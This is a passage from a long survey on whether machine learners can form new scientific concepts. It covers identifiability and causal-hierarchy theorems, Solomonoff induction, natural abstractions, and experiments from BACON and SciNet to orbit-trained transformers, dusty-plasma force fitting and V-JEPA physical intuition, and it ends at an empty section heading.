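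*Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that a learner cannot tell from data alone whether its representation is disentangled. A representation is disentangled if changing one true factor, such as the position of an object in a picture, changes only one number in the representation. The theorem assumes at least two independent factors, z, and a learner that sees only the finished pictures. Infinitely many reversible functions f then give f(z) exactly the same distribution as z, even though each new factor depends on every old one. A world whose true factors were f(z) could produce the same pictures. A representation that is disentangled for one of these worlds is entangled for the other, and the learner cannot tell which world it is in.

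The theorem covers arbitrary data, but real pictures might have structure that leads a learner to the right factors. Locatello and colleagues allow for this, and *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) repeats that some models may naturally settle on the true factors. Locatello and colleagues tested this by training more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven sets of fairly simple images. The random starting point and the tuning mattered more than the choice of method. Some models were well disentangled, but there seemed to be no way to identify them without consulting the true factors. The more disentangled models also did not seem to need fewer examples to learn later tasks, which raises some doubt about how much is lost when a learner ends up with the "wrong" factors.

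### Causes

Passive data can also leave open which variable causes which. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) follows the computer scientist Judea Pearl in dividing questions about causes into three levels. Observational questions are about how often Y happens in cases where X happens. Interventional questions are about how often Y would happen if somebody made X happen. Counterfactual questions are about whether Y would still have happened in a particular case if X had not. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) explains that answers at a higher level determine those at the levels below.

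Bareinboim and colleagues proved that the reverse almost never holds, a result known as the causal hierarchy theorem. For almost every causal model, another model matches it on all observations but predicts a different effect for some intervention. "Almost every" here means that exceptions exist but a model picked at random has zero probability of being one, just as a random point on a ruler has zero probability of lying at exactly one half.

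Suppose two variables, X and Y, each equal 1 in half of all cases and agree in 90% of them. X may be a fair coin toss that Y copies with a 10% chance of error, or Y may be the coin toss and X the copy. Either way, both variables are 1 in 45% of cases, both are 0 in another 45%, and they differ in the remaining 10%, so even a million more passive observations would not show which one causes the other. When an experimenter sets X to 1, the probability that Y is 1 becomes 0.9 if X causes Y but stays at 0.5 if Y causes X, because changing the copy does not affect the original. Twenty such trials would usually be enough to tell the two apart, since Y should equal 1 in about 18 of them if X is the cause and about 10 if Y is.

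Even then, a result of 0.5 would leave a third possibility, that X and Y both copy some hidden variable. To rule that out, somebody would have to set Y as well and see whether X changes. Perfect experiments still leave counterfactual questions open. Suppose half of patients recover with a drug and half recover without it. The drug might do nothing, or it might cure everyone who would otherwise have stayed ill and harm everyone who would otherwise have recovered. A trial that compares the two groups gives the same totals in both cases.

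The theorem applies even to large neural networks, which can in principle approximate almost any pattern in data. *The Causal-Neural Connection* (2021) describes several neural models that match the same observations but give different answers about interventions. Assumptions are also needed outside causal inference. *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (2020) compares the requirement to regression, in which infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points and the analyst has to prefer some of them. The theorem is about learners that start without knowing which variables could influence which. Scientists who already know this can often use Pearl's rules of calculation, the do-calculus, to work out the effect of an intervention from passive data.

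### What can settle the matter

One remedy is to use the order in which the data arrived. Suppose the pupils sit exams every year, and the correlation from one year to the next is 0.9 for verbal ability but only 0.5 for numerical ability. This year's G then has a covariance of (0.9 − 0.5)/2 = 0.2 with last year's D. G and D are independent within any one year but not across years, so the data now support V and N over G and D. If both abilities were equally persistent, the covariance would be zero and the extra years would not help. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) describes the factors as "seriously unidentifiable" when the mixing is nonlinear and the data have no such structure. Hyvärinen and colleagues review proofs that time structure can make the factors identifiable if successive moments are linked strongly enough.

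Data from changing environments can also identify the true factors. Suppose that numerical ability varies more in a second school, with a variance of 4. G and D now have a correlation of −0.6, while V and N are still independent. The learner has to assume that the true factors stay independent in both schools and that the exams work the same way in both.

The nonlinear proof compares how probable the same observation is in different environments. This probability depends on the factors and on how the unknown mixing function stretches the data. The stretching is the same in every environment, so it cancels when the learner subtracts the log probability in one environment from that in another. With more environments than factors, and enough variety among them, the remaining equations determine each factor up to a transformation of that factor alone. In the simplest models, they determine only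 the square of a factor, so its sign remains unknown. *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA* (2019) applies this idea to a family of deep generative models, whose earlier versions were not identifiable.

Comparing data from different environments can also reveal the direction of a cause, without anyone having to set the variables. Suppose that X causes Y as before, but in a second hospital X is 1 in 80% of cases. Among cases where X is 1, Y is still 1 in 90%. Among cases where Y is 1, the share in which X is 1 has risen from 90% to about 97%. Only the second relation changed, as we would expect if X is the cause and only its frequency changed. But a hidden common cause, or a simultaneous change in how Y responds to X, could make this inference wrong.

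A learner can also prefer sparse explanations, in which each factor affects only a few observations. If five essay papers depend only on V and five arithmetic papers depend only on N, then V and N need ten links to the exams, while G and D need twenty. This preference assumes that the real factors are sparse, so it would mislead the learner if the exams really measured overall ability and the split between papers were an accident.

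Causal representation learning combines the two problems by trying to recover both the latent variables and the causal links between them from data such as pixels. Burak Varıcı and colleagues (2025) proved that, under certain conditions, one suitable intervention on each latent variable is enough when the data are a linear function of the latent variables, and two are enough when they are not. Dingling Yao and colleagues (2025) argued that many methods in this field work because something known stays constant between groups of data, whether or not an intervention created the groups. If they are right, physical action may be less essential than the field's talk of interventions implies. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) studies models that fit the same history but disagree about interventions, and measures how far a learner has to go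 beyond the observed data to resolve the disagreement.

Most of these remedies do not require a body. Ordinary video has time order. Logs from different hospitals or countries provide changing environments, as long as somebody noted where each record came from. A developer can write a preference for sparsity into the training objective without adding any data. Interventions require someone to act, but not necessarily the learner. Drug trials leave records of interventions, as do websites that show visitors different pages at random. A simulator can supply as many interventions as needed, although the outcomes follow whatever laws its programmers put in. A learner needs a body, or at least instruments under its control, mainly when it has thought of a quantity that nobody has yet manipulated. Many new concepts about the physical world are likely to involve such quantities.

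### Learning any regularity with unlimited computation

The theory behind AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent, seems at first to contradict these results. Its predictive half is Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. The hypotheses are computer programs, and a program of L bits gets a starting weight of 2^(−L). The method discards programs that make wrong predictions and combines the predictions of the rest according to their weights.

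Suppose a 1,000-bit program generates the data exactly. Its weight is 2^(−1000), so the combined vote assigns the true sequence at least that probability, however long the sequence gets. The total penalty, measured as −log₂ p as in language-model training, therefore never exceeds 1,000 bits. Each time the vote assigns the true next symbol a probability below one half, the penalty is more than 1 bit, so this happens fewer than 1,000 times in total. Similar bounds hold when the data are partly random. If a short program for the motion of the planets includes something equivalent to the concept "force", the learner ends up predicting as if it had that concept, even though nobody supplied it.

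This is consistent with the identifiability theorems, which concern hypotheses that predict the same data. If the program in which X causes Y is 3 bits shorter than the program in which Y causes X, Solomonoff's learner gives it 8 times the weight at the start, and still does after a billion passive observations. A different programming language might make the other program shorter. Genewein and colleagues note that the choice of language may matter in practice, although many people consider it irrelevant because translating between two languages adds only a fixed number of bits. When the data cannot separate two hypotheses, the choice affects their relative weights however much data arrives.

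AIXI can act as well as predict, so it could set X and observe the result, but nobody can build it. Genewein and colleagues suggest viewing pretraining as a "resource-bounded approximation of universal compression that improves with scale". That gives some reason for optimism about large networks, but the guarantee applies to the ideal learner, and no theorem establishes how much of it holds for a network of realistic size.

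### Learning from other people's experiments

A language model learns passively, but its training text includes experimental results as well as observational data. If a paper reports that researchers set X to 1 in two hundred trials and that Y was 1 in 181 of those trials, a reader has evidence about an intervention without having performed one. The causal hierarchy theorem therefore does not rule out language models learning about causes.

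In a 2023 paper on the passive learning of active causal strategies, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues trained agents to imitate an expert that first tested which variables affected which, then used what it had found to reach a goal. The agents never chose an action during training, but they learned how to experiment by watching the expert. When they could act afterwards, they discovered and used causal links that had never occurred in their training data. They still had to act to discover those links, so passive training delayed the need for intervention but didn't remove it.

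Genewein and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Pedro Ortega and colleagues that records can be "causally insufficient" for learning to act. Suppose a model learns from the notes of doctors who prescribed antibiotics after seeing test results that the notes omit. In the notes, a prescription is good evidence of a bacterial infection. If the model then writes a prescription itself, it may treat its own choice as the same evidence and assign a high probability to an infection that nobody has tested for.

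In 2024, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind proved that any agent that makes good decisions under a wide enough range of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. The model can be inferred from the agent's choices. Suppose the agent is offered a ticket that pays £1 if Y is 1, and is told that somebody has set X to 1. If it will pay up to 90p, it must in effect believe that X causes Y, and if it stops at 50p, it must believe that X does not. Their proof covers decisions that do not themselves alter the environment.

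Together with the causal hierarchy theorem, Richens and Everitt's result implies that an agent that has only observed cannot be reliable under all such changes unless it began with the right assumptions. But their theorem takes the list of variables as given. An agent could pass their test with a perfect causal model of quantities that people named long ago, so passing would not show that it had discovered a new quantity.

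### Whether different learners arrive at the same concepts

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, has argued that we should expect machines to learn concepts people can recognise, even if many sets of factors fit the same data. He calls this view the natural abstraction hypothesis. He suggests that distant parts of the world affect each other only through a small amount of summary information, so a wide range of learners will come to use the same summaries as concepts. For example, a gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but little about them matters on the far side of the room except the temperature and pressure.

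Wentworth and David Lorell have proved theorems about such summaries, which they call natural latents. The simplest case involves two parts of the world, A and B. A latent variable is natural if it accounts for everything A and B have in common, so that they are independent once its value is known, and if an observer can work out its value from either part alone. The bias of a coin comes close to being a natural latent for two batches of 500 tosses. Once the bias is known, one batch gives no further information about the other, and an observer can estimate the bias from either batch to within about two percentage points.

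Suppose one learner has a variable M that accounts for everything A and B have in common, and another has a variable R that can be computed from either A or B alone. Given M, A and B are independent, so the value of R computed from A is independent of the value computed from B. But these two values are always equal, and independent quantities can always be equal only if both are constant. R is therefore fixed once M is fixed. This means the first learner can translate the second learner's concept into its own, even if the two share only their predictions. Wentworth and Lorell show that this result survives small errors in the conditions.

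The theorem guarantees less than the hypothesis claims. It does not show that natural latents exist for most of the things that matter, which is an empirical question. It also does not solve the rotation problem. If each of two large batches of exams reveals both abilities, the pair V and N is a natural latent for the batches, but so is the pair G and D, since each pair determines the other. Two learners would therefore have the same information but might divide it into different variables.

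If natural abstractions exist, a machine that learned from sensors could reach ideas like "temperature" without human text, contrary to Neil Lawrence's suggestion that machines may never need such abstractions. But people have observed the everyday world for so long that they may already have found most of the natural abstractions at that scale. The best places to look for new ones would then be where human senses and memory are poor, such as the joint activity of thousands of genes.

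### What an architecture can represent

An identifiable concept might still be impossible for a network to learn because the network cannot represent it. *On Binding Objects to Symbols* (Achille and Soatto, 2022) defines a concept by all the data it could ever produce. For a physical object, this is everything sensors could record of it given infinite time. A learner understands the concept once it has settled, after finitely many examples, on a program that is correct on all the remaining data.

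A standard feed-forward network, which passes its input through a fixed series of layers once, provably cannot represent "even number". If the number enters as a single quantity, a network made of the usual building blocks can change its output between "even" and "odd" only finitely many times, so beyond some point every number gets the same answer. A network with a loop can represent the concept by subtracting 1 at each step, flipping a switch each time, and reading the switch when it reaches zero.

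This limitation is real but easy to overstate. Achille and Soatto acknowledge that a network designed to look only at the last digit would succeed. A single sine-wave component, which their proof excludes, would also work. A language model effectively has a loop, because it runs the same network again for every token it produces. Achille and Soatto accept that transformers (the architecture behind most language models) can in principle represent any computable concept, but they worry that current training methods will not find the concept.

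Achille and Soatto explain this with a rough analogy to physics. Learning a concept may require a network to store more information before its predictions improve, which acts as a barrier. The time to cross a barrier grows exponentially with its height. If the noise in training is one unit, crossing a barrier of 20 units takes time proportional to e²⁰, or about 485 million. Crossing two barriers of 10 units each takes about 44,000 in total, in the same units. Concepts that improve predictions in stages are therefore much easier to learn than concepts that improve them only when complete. Achille and Soatto present this as a qualitative picture, not as a way to calculate what a particular network will learn. It suggests that "force", which became useful only together with a new account of motion, is harder to learn than "wheel".

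Achille and Soatto also give a reason for machines to control their own sensors. In the game of twenty questions, well-chosen questions can distinguish about a million possibilities. Hearing the answers to every question in the language, in alphabetical order, would eventually provide as much information, but it would take far longer. Similarly, a camera that can move can look behind an obstacle, while a fixed camera can see what is there only if the obstacle moves. Achille and Soatto conclude that an active sensor can tell physical objects apart in finite time, but an outsider can never be certain that it has done so, and testing has to continue.

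They find no such benefit for sound. Their model adds any sound the learner makes to the sounds already present, and it treats echoes as noise. Bats navigate by echoes, so the result seems to reflect the model rather than sound itself, which illustrates how much these theorems depend on their assumptions.

### People face the same limits

The theorems about data apply to any learner, including a child. The image on a baby's retina is a nonlinear mixture of shape, position and lighting, and infinitely many other sets of factors would account for it. Babies learn to see objects anyway. Evolution has given them helpful biases, their experience arrives in order, and they can grab and drop things. Engineers can give a machine some version of each. Experiments have to show whether the biases they build in are as good as a baby's. Fodor's argument similarly left open how much a learner has to start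 with.

Scientists have also drawn causal conclusions about systems they could not intervene on, such as the planets. Under the causal hierarchy theorem, Newton could not have worked out from a record of planetary positions alone what would happen if the Sun were twice as massive. His theory gives an answer because he assumed that one law governs both the planets and falling objects on Earth, which people can experiment on. A machine with the same records could make the same assumption, and the theorems give no reason to think that only a person could.

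Human science also has different sets of concepts that fit the same data equally well. Physicists can describe a swinging pendulum in terms of forces, as Newton did, or energy, as Joseph-Louis Lagrange and William Rowan Hamilton did later. The two descriptions make the same predictions, so no observation of a pendulum could show that one set of concepts is the true one. Physicists kept both, and the energy description turned out to be the better starting point for quantum mechanics, though nobody could have known that when Hamilton wrote it down.

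## Experiments with networks trained on measurements, images and video

The theorems set limits on what a learner can conclude from its data, but only experiments show which concepts a particular program forms. An early and much-discussed example is BACON, a series of programs that Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and colleagues wrote starting in the late 1970s. BACON applied explicit rules to tables of numbers instead of using a neural network, so its makers could follow every step.

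### BACON and the choice of variables

Langley and Zytkow (1988), in *Data-Driven Approaches to Empirical Discovery*, describe how it worked. When two quantities rise together, BACON defines their ratio as a new quantity. When one rises as the other falls, it defines their product. When a quantity stays constant, it reports a law. The first version received the distances D of three imaginary planets from the Sun (1, 4 and 9) and the times P that they took to go round it (1, 8 and 27). It had to find a relation between the two columns:

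1. D and P rise together, so BACON defines D/P, which is 1, 0.5 and 0.33.
2. D rises as D/P falls, so BACON defines their product, D²/P, which is 1, 2 and 3.
3. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so BACON defines their product, D³/P², which is 1, 1 and 1.

D³/P² is the same for every planet, which is Kepler's third law. The search was this short because somebody had already picked out distance and period from everything astronomers record about planets. People can also find the law from these two quantities. In *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes*, 14 people received the real distances and periods without being told what the numbers represented. Four of them found the law, and a fifth came close.

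The philosopher of science Albrecht Heeffer objects that BACON's data were often nothing like what the original scientists had. He points out in *Models of Scientific Discovery* that BACON's makers admitted they had contrived the three planets to fit the law exactly. A later version, BACON.3, used realistic figures for each planet's distance D and a slope s, which is evidently the planet's speed around the Sun in degrees per day (0.986 for the Earth). The product D³s² comes to about 0.97 for all six planets, allowing for rounding. *Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3* also lists the ideal gas law among the program's successes.

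Heeffer's other case is the law of refraction, which relates the angle at which light enters water to the angle at which it continues. The program received the sines of the angles, although finding out that sines matter was most of the original problem. Three of the "sines" in its table are also greater than 1, which is impossible. The historical data would have been worse. For many centuries the main authority was Ptolemy's table from the second century, and Heeffer found that its air-to-water column fits a simple formula perfectly:

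r = 0.825i − 0.0025i²

where i is the angle in air and r the angle in water, both in degrees. The formula is wrong as physics. Heeffer thinks Ptolemy smoothed his readings so that each step in the table was half a degree smaller than the last, as Babylonian astronomers did. A curve-fitting program would have found Ptolemy's smoothing rule and had no reason to look further.

BACON.4 came closer to forming concepts. It could choose the settings of an experiment and request the result, and it could attach a number to each object, which is how it arrived at properties such as mass and specific heat. It also kept a list of the terms it defined, and the same rules could use them to build further terms. Many later neural networks find hidden quantities in much rawer data, but they don't keep such a list. Forming a useful internal variable and stabilising it for reuse are separate achievements, and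 an experiment may show only one of them.

### Hidden variables behind angles and pixels

In *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks* (2018), Raban Iten and colleagues gave a neural network, SciNet, measurements that did not include the quantities it needed. SciNet received the directions of the Sun and Mars as seen from Earth at one moment and had to predict both directions for later weeks. The training data were 3,665 simulated weekly observations spanning Copernicus's lifetime. The network had to compress its input into two numbers, and it could change each number from one week to the next only by adding a fixed amount.

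Seen from Earth, Mars sometimes appears to stop and move backwards, so its direction doesn't change by a fixed amount each week. Seen from the Sun, the Earth advances by about 6.9 degrees a week and Mars by about 3.7, if their orbits are treated as circles. When Iten and colleagues plotted SciNet's two numbers against these Sun-centred angles, each number was a weighted sum of both angles. The network had not isolated either planet's angle and did not need to, because any weighted sum of two steadily growing angles also grows steadily.

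The researchers imposed the requirement of steady change, and the result depended heavily on it. The hint was fair, since Copernicus was himself committed to uniform circular motion. *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning* (2024) repeated the experiment with a network that also learns how its hidden variables change over time. The network again stored weighted sums of the Sun-centred angles.

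Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021) worked from video, which is rawer than a list of angles. In *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, they filmed moving systems and asked how many numbers are needed to describe each one. A double pendulum, one rod hanging from the end of another, needs four: two angles and the speeds at which they change. Their network took two frames of video and predicted the next two, passing all the information through a short list of numbers. The researchers then estimated how many of those numbers could vary independently.

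The estimate can be understood by counting a point's neighbours. Doubling the distance from the point brings in about four times as many neighbours if the points lie on a curved sheet, and about 16 times as many if they fill a four-dimensional space. For the double pendulum, the estimate was about 4.7, somewhat above the true value of 4. For a video of flames, where nobody knows the true value, it was about 24. A second network then compressed the description to the estimated number of variables.

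These variables were enough to predict the motion, but they were hard to interpret. Two of the four for the double pendulum roughly followed the angles of the rods, and the researchers could not match the other two to speeds, energies or anything else they tried. We would expect this from non-identifiability, since many different sets of four variables can carry the same information. *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) adds a preference for variables that change smoothly and then fits a rule for how they change. Smoothness makes the variables easier to analyse, but it doesn't turn them into angles and speeds.

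In both experiments the researchers chose a single system, kept the camera or the observer in one place, and built in a bottleneck that forced the network to compress its input. Each network formed variables for that system, but neither experiment tested whether a network could apply a variable learned from one pendulum to a different machine. That kind of reuse is a large part of what makes "angle" a concept.

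### A transformer trained on orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, did test for reuse. They simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one star and up to ten planets, and represented each system as a sequence of positions, recorded weekly in half the sequences and every six months in the rest. They trained a 109-million-parameter transformer to predict the next position. Each coordinate was a token, as in a language model, with 7,000 possible values between −50 and 50 astronomical units (AU, the distance from the Earth to the Sun).

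The model's predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position on systems outside the training set. When the model ran on its own predictions for 100 steps, its average squared error was still about a thousand times smaller than that of a baseline that assumed the planet did not move.

Vafa and colleagues then asked whether the transformer had learned anything like Newton's mechanics. In Newton's theory, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies make up the state of the system, and the state determines everything that happens next. Their test, the inductive bias probe, has three steps:

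1. Invent a quantity that depends only on the state, and label 100 examples with its value.
2. Train the model briefly on those examples (a step called fine-tuning), then have it predict the quantity for new orbits.
3. Repeat this with 100 different invented quantities, and check whether orbits in similar states consistently get similar predictions.

A model that organises orbits by Newtonian state should pass the test whichever quantity the researchers invent. The transformer did badly, often giving similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

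The researchers also tried the most important quantity in Newton's account, force. The gravitational force between a planet and its star is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the transformer on the true forces at 1% of the points in the orbits of our own solar system. Its predictions for the other points were poor, in strength and in direction.

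They then fine-tuned the model to predict the strength of the force in about 9,000 simulated systems, and used symbolic regression, a program that searches for a formula, to summarise its predictions on other systems. Five samples of systems gave five different formulas, including F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and F ∝ cos(cos(e^m₂)). When the predictions came instead from a simple method that had access to the true state and guessed each force from the two most similar examples, the same program found Newton's law every time.

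Vafa and colleagues interpret this as the transformer building a different law for each sample. It seems more likely that the predictions followed no simple law, since symbolic regression always returns some formula, even when there is no good one. Three of the five formulas don't contain distance, although changes in distance alone can alter the true force by a factor of thousands. One of those three, cos(cos(2.19m₁)), can only take values between about 0.54 and 1.

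The model may also have lacked the information it needed to work out the force. A planet's path hardly depends on its own mass, because all bodies fall at the same rate. Positions alone therefore can't reveal the planet's mass, and without it nobody could work out the strength of the force. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two labelled points from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data. They also trained a second model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where each visibly moves the other, but still got a wrong law, F ∝ m₁/e^r. The test on our own solar system avoids the problem, because they rescaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1. The model only had to learn that the force points at the Sun and weakens with the square of the distance, and it failed.

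A smaller trial used three language models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions of a planet and the strength of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the others. The prompt mentioned a planet orbiting the Sun but did not say that the numbers were forces. Most of the predictions were poor. These models had certainly read Newton's law many times, so the trial tested whether they could recognise when to use a concept more than whether they had it. It covered only five solar systems, and much stronger models now exist.

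Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in the board game Othello. Models trained on lists of moves nearly always proposed legal ones, but on new tasks they tended to treat two different positions alike if both allowed the same next moves. The models had kept the information they needed for the training task but lost some of the other differences between positions. Still, they had learned something reusable, even if it was not a clean representation of the board. When the new task was to say which player had more pieces, a transformer that had first learned to predict moves was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for one that started from scratch.

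### Changing what the network prefers

The orbit result could mean that learning from data doesn't lead to concepts like force, or that this network had the wrong inductive bias. Earlier work favoured the second explanation. In 2023 Pablo Lemos and colleagues trained a different kind of network on about 30 years of real solar-system data and recovered Newton's law of gravitation, along with the masses of the bodies. But they had built Newton's laws of motion into the network, so the idea that forces cause acceleration came from people.

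Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, tried to get the same result with weaker hints. They first inspected Vafa's transformer and found that it represented space poorly. Because each of the 7,000 values was a separate token, the model started with no information that value 3,500 lies next to value 3,501, and it learned this only roughly from examples. A circular orbit, translated into the model's internal numbers, became four fuzzy clouds. Without accurate positions, the model could not compute the accurate distances that Newton's law requires.

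More data improves the spatial map, but finer divisions require more of it. In small-scale tests, doubling the number of possible values required about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. Liu and colleagues therefore gave the network ordinary continuous coordinates. With these, small errors accumulated until the predicted planet fell into the Sun or flew away. They solved this by adding random noise to past positions during training, so that the network learned to recover from slightly wrong inputs.

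The resulting network predicted orbits well, but it worked more like Kepler, who described orbits as ellipses, than Newton, who explained them by force. The researchers examined the network with linear probes, which check whether a weighted sum of its internal numbers matches a given quantity. When the network was given the last 100 positions, weighted sums matched the dimensions of the orbit's ellipse with an R² of 0.998, where 1 is a perfect match. The match with force was looser, at about 0.9.

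Liu and colleagues then let the network see only the last two positions. The match with force rose to 0.999, and the match with the ellipse fell to about 0.9. The reason is visible in Newton's mechanics. For a short time step Δt,

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

where r is the planet's position and a is its acceleration. The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last one bends it. A network that sees 100 positions can find the ellipse and follow it round. A network that sees two has to work out a, which is the force divided by the planet's mass.

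It is impressive that such a small change led the network to represent force, but the setup left few other solutions. In the simulations, every planet orbited the same star, so the acceleration depended only on the planet's position. With stars of different masses, as in Vafa's data, two positions would not reveal how strongly the star pulls, and the network would need at least a third. The researchers also chose to use two positions because they knew that Newton's equation has this form. Networks that saw more positions predicted better, so selecting only for the lowest error would have favored a Keplerian model.

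Liu and colleagues call their hints simple and general, which seems fair, since the idea that the near future depends on the recent past is useful in most of physics. They concede that a linear probe only finds a quantity the researcher already has in mind. A probe can show that a variable is present, but not whether the network can use it for something new, which Vafa's fine-tuning test measures. Liu and colleagues did not run that test, so they showed that a representation of force can form in a transformer, but not whether the network could reuse it.

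Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, did fine-tune their networks on force. They kept Vafa's tokens, but one version records positions relative to the star and has an extra training task, predicting how the network's internal description of a planet will change when the planet moves. This task needs no information about forces or masses. The researchers gave each network 25 force labels per orbit for fine-tuning, then scored the direction of the predicted force on a scale where 1 is exactly right and 0 is a right angle away. Across eight planets and two sampling rates, the score was 0.34 for the plain network and 0.54 for the modified one. When they doubled the star's mass without retraining, the scores fell to 0.27 and 0.41.

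This is progress on reuse, but a score of 0.54 corresponds to an error of nearly 60 degrees, even though the correct direction is always towards the star. The result also rests on a single pretraining run of each network. The same paper shows how easily supplied knowledge can look like discovery. When the researchers trained a network to report angular momentum, which stays constant along an orbit, its average squared error in forecasting positions fell from 0.86 to 0.14 AU² over five runs. But angular momentum depends on mass and velocity, which the plain network had not received. Once both networks had those inputs, the error was 0.23 without the extra training and 0.14 with it, and the network with the extra training was more accurate in only three of the five runs.

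These experiments show that networks trained on raw positions can form a variable like force. They also suggest that training for accurate prediction is not enough to produce one. In each successful experiment, someone restricted the network using a fact about mechanics that physicists already knew. A machine exploring an unfamiliar subject would have to find the right restriction itself. It could try many, but it would also need a reason to prefer the Newtonian network to the Keplerian one, which predicts better. Newton's theory has the advantage on other problems, such as tides and falling apples, so a machine trained only on orbits could not detect that advantage.

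### A correction to plasma physics

All these systems rediscovered things people already knew. In a 2025 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Wentao Yu, Justin Burton and colleagues at Emory University used a similar approach on a problem where the accepted answers were partly wrong. They studied dusty plasma, an electrically charged gas with small solid particles floating in it. Physicists had no exact theory of how the particles push and pull on one another through the gas.

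The researchers filmed particles in a vacuum chamber and reconstructed their paths in three dimensions. They trained a network to predict each particle's acceleration from the particles' positions, sizes and speeds. The network had separate parts for drag from the gas, forces from the surroundings and forces between pairs of particles. The researchers did not require the forces between two particles to be equal and opposite. That would follow from Newton's third law if the two particles were isolated, but here the gas flowing past them can carry away momentum.

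The fitted forces accounted for more than 99% of the variation in acceleration. To check that the parts of the network represented the intended quantities, Yu and colleagues calculated the particles' masses in two independent ways, and the results agreed. The forces were lopsided, so a higher particle could attract a lower one while the lower one repelled the higher. Theorists had expected something like this, but the network measured it precisely.

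It also contradicted two common assumptions. Physicists had usually assumed that a particle's charge is proportional to its radius, but the forces the network learned implied a different relation that varied with the conditions in the gas. Physicists had also assumed that the distance over which the force fades is the same for all particles, but it turned out to depend on their size.

This is a discovery from measurements that no text about plasma could have supplied, because the text was wrong. It did not introduce a new primitive, since force, mass, charge and drag were already in the design and the network filled in curves that the researchers knew how to read. That is also why they could trust the result. Chen's variables for a flame assume much less, and nobody has found a use for them in a theory of fire. At least for now, there seems to be a trade-off between how much a network could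 add to human concepts and how easily people can check and adopt what it finds.

### Number in vision networks

Some vision networks form something like a concept without being trained to. Khaled Nasr, Pooja Viswanathan and Andreas Nieder reported in 2019 on a network that had learned to sort about 1.2 million photographs into 1,000 categories, such as breeds of dog and types of vehicle. Its training did not involve counting. They showed it patterns of 1 to 30 dots and recorded the responses of its units, the simple elements that make up the network. About a tenth of the units in its last feature layer each responded most strongly to a particular number of dots. They still did so when the researchers changed the size, spacing and arrangement of the dots, so they were not just responding to the total area the dots covered.

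The units also resembled neurons in monkeys' brains. A unit that responded most strongly to 4 dots responded a little to 3 and 5, and a unit that responded most strongly to 20 responded to a much wider range. The infants Carey describes estimate larger quantities in the same approximate way.

In their thought experiment about apples, chairs and people, Cao and Yang ask whether a model would come up with "number" and keep it. These units are some evidence that a model could come up with it, since they show that a variable that tracks quantity can form without training on mathematics. However, dots on a plain background are a much easier case than apples and chairs.

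Cao and Yang note that a system can introduce a new concept either with a new symbol or by giving an existing symbol a new and stable meaning. The network did neither. It kept sorting photographs as before, while Nasr and his colleagues noticed the units, compared them across patterns and called what they found number. Units like these also cannot represent "exactly seven" or the idea that every number has a successor, which children seem to get from learning to count.

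In 2021, Gwangsu Kim and colleagues found number units even in a network with random parameters that had never been trained on images. Many units in such a network respond more as the number of dots rises, and others respond less. A unit that adds the two kinds of signal in the right proportions will respond most to an intermediate number, and in a large random network some units do this by chance.

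The units in the trained network are therefore weak evidence that it learned the concept from data. They are closer to what Fodor would have predicted, a concept that is built in. But a concept that arises from a network's general structure still doesn't come from human text, which is relevant to the abstraction barrier. Kim's network had no process for picking out the few thousand useful units from the rest and building on them.

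### Expectations about objects in video

Infants look longer at impossible events, such as a toy vanishing behind a screen, and psychologists use this to study what infants expect of objects. In 2025 Quentin Garrido and colleagues at Meta applied the same method to V-JEPA, a network that learns from video by predicting hidden parts. It predicts a second copy of the network's internal representation of each hidden part, rather than the pixels, so it can ignore details like the flicker of leaves.

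The researchers showed V-JEPA pairs of videos that were the same except that one contained an impossible event. They counted an answer as correct if the network's prediction error was higher for the impossible video, so guessing would score 50%. On one standard set of tests, V-JEPA scored 98%. It did well on whether objects continue to exist when hidden, and less well on collisions and other interactions between objects. On two other sets, it scored between 60% and 70%. A network that predicted pixels and several language models that accept video all scored close to chance.

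V-JEPA received no labels and no text about physics, and a version trained on only about a week of footage still beat chance. So expectations about objects don't have to come from language or be present at birth, where the idea of core knowledge places them. They also don't seem to require a body, since V-JEPA was trained only on video. However, people filmed the videos and chose what to film. Garrido and colleagues measured surprise and did not identify an internal variable for "object", so it is unclear how general the expectations are.

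In June 2025, Florian Bordes and colleagues, also at Meta, released IntPhys 2, a harder set of tests with more realistic scenes and moving cameras. Most models they tried scored about 50%, while people were nearly always right.

Bingyi Kang and colleagues examined the same question with video generators in 2024, using simulated balls that roll, fall and collide. Their models were accurate for speeds and sizes like those in training, and larger models did better on new combinations of familiar objects. The models failed outside the training range, and making them larger did not help. They seemed to imitate the most similar training example, and they gave colour more weight than shape. After training on red balls and blue squares, a model shown a blue ball turned it into a square.

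Christou and colleagues also trained a network of the V-JEPA type on simulated pendulums, using labels for position and speed as well as images. Its typical error was about 50 degrees when it forecast 20 seconds of swinging from two frames. Adding a component that calculates the pendulum's motion from an energy function cut this to about 13 degrees. The two networks made identical visual predictions, so the improvement came entirely from the added mechanics, whose general form the researchers had supplied. A network can therefore detect that something impossible has happened, or follow a motion briefly, without having a variable precise enough to predict the motion much further ahead.

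### Whether different networks converge

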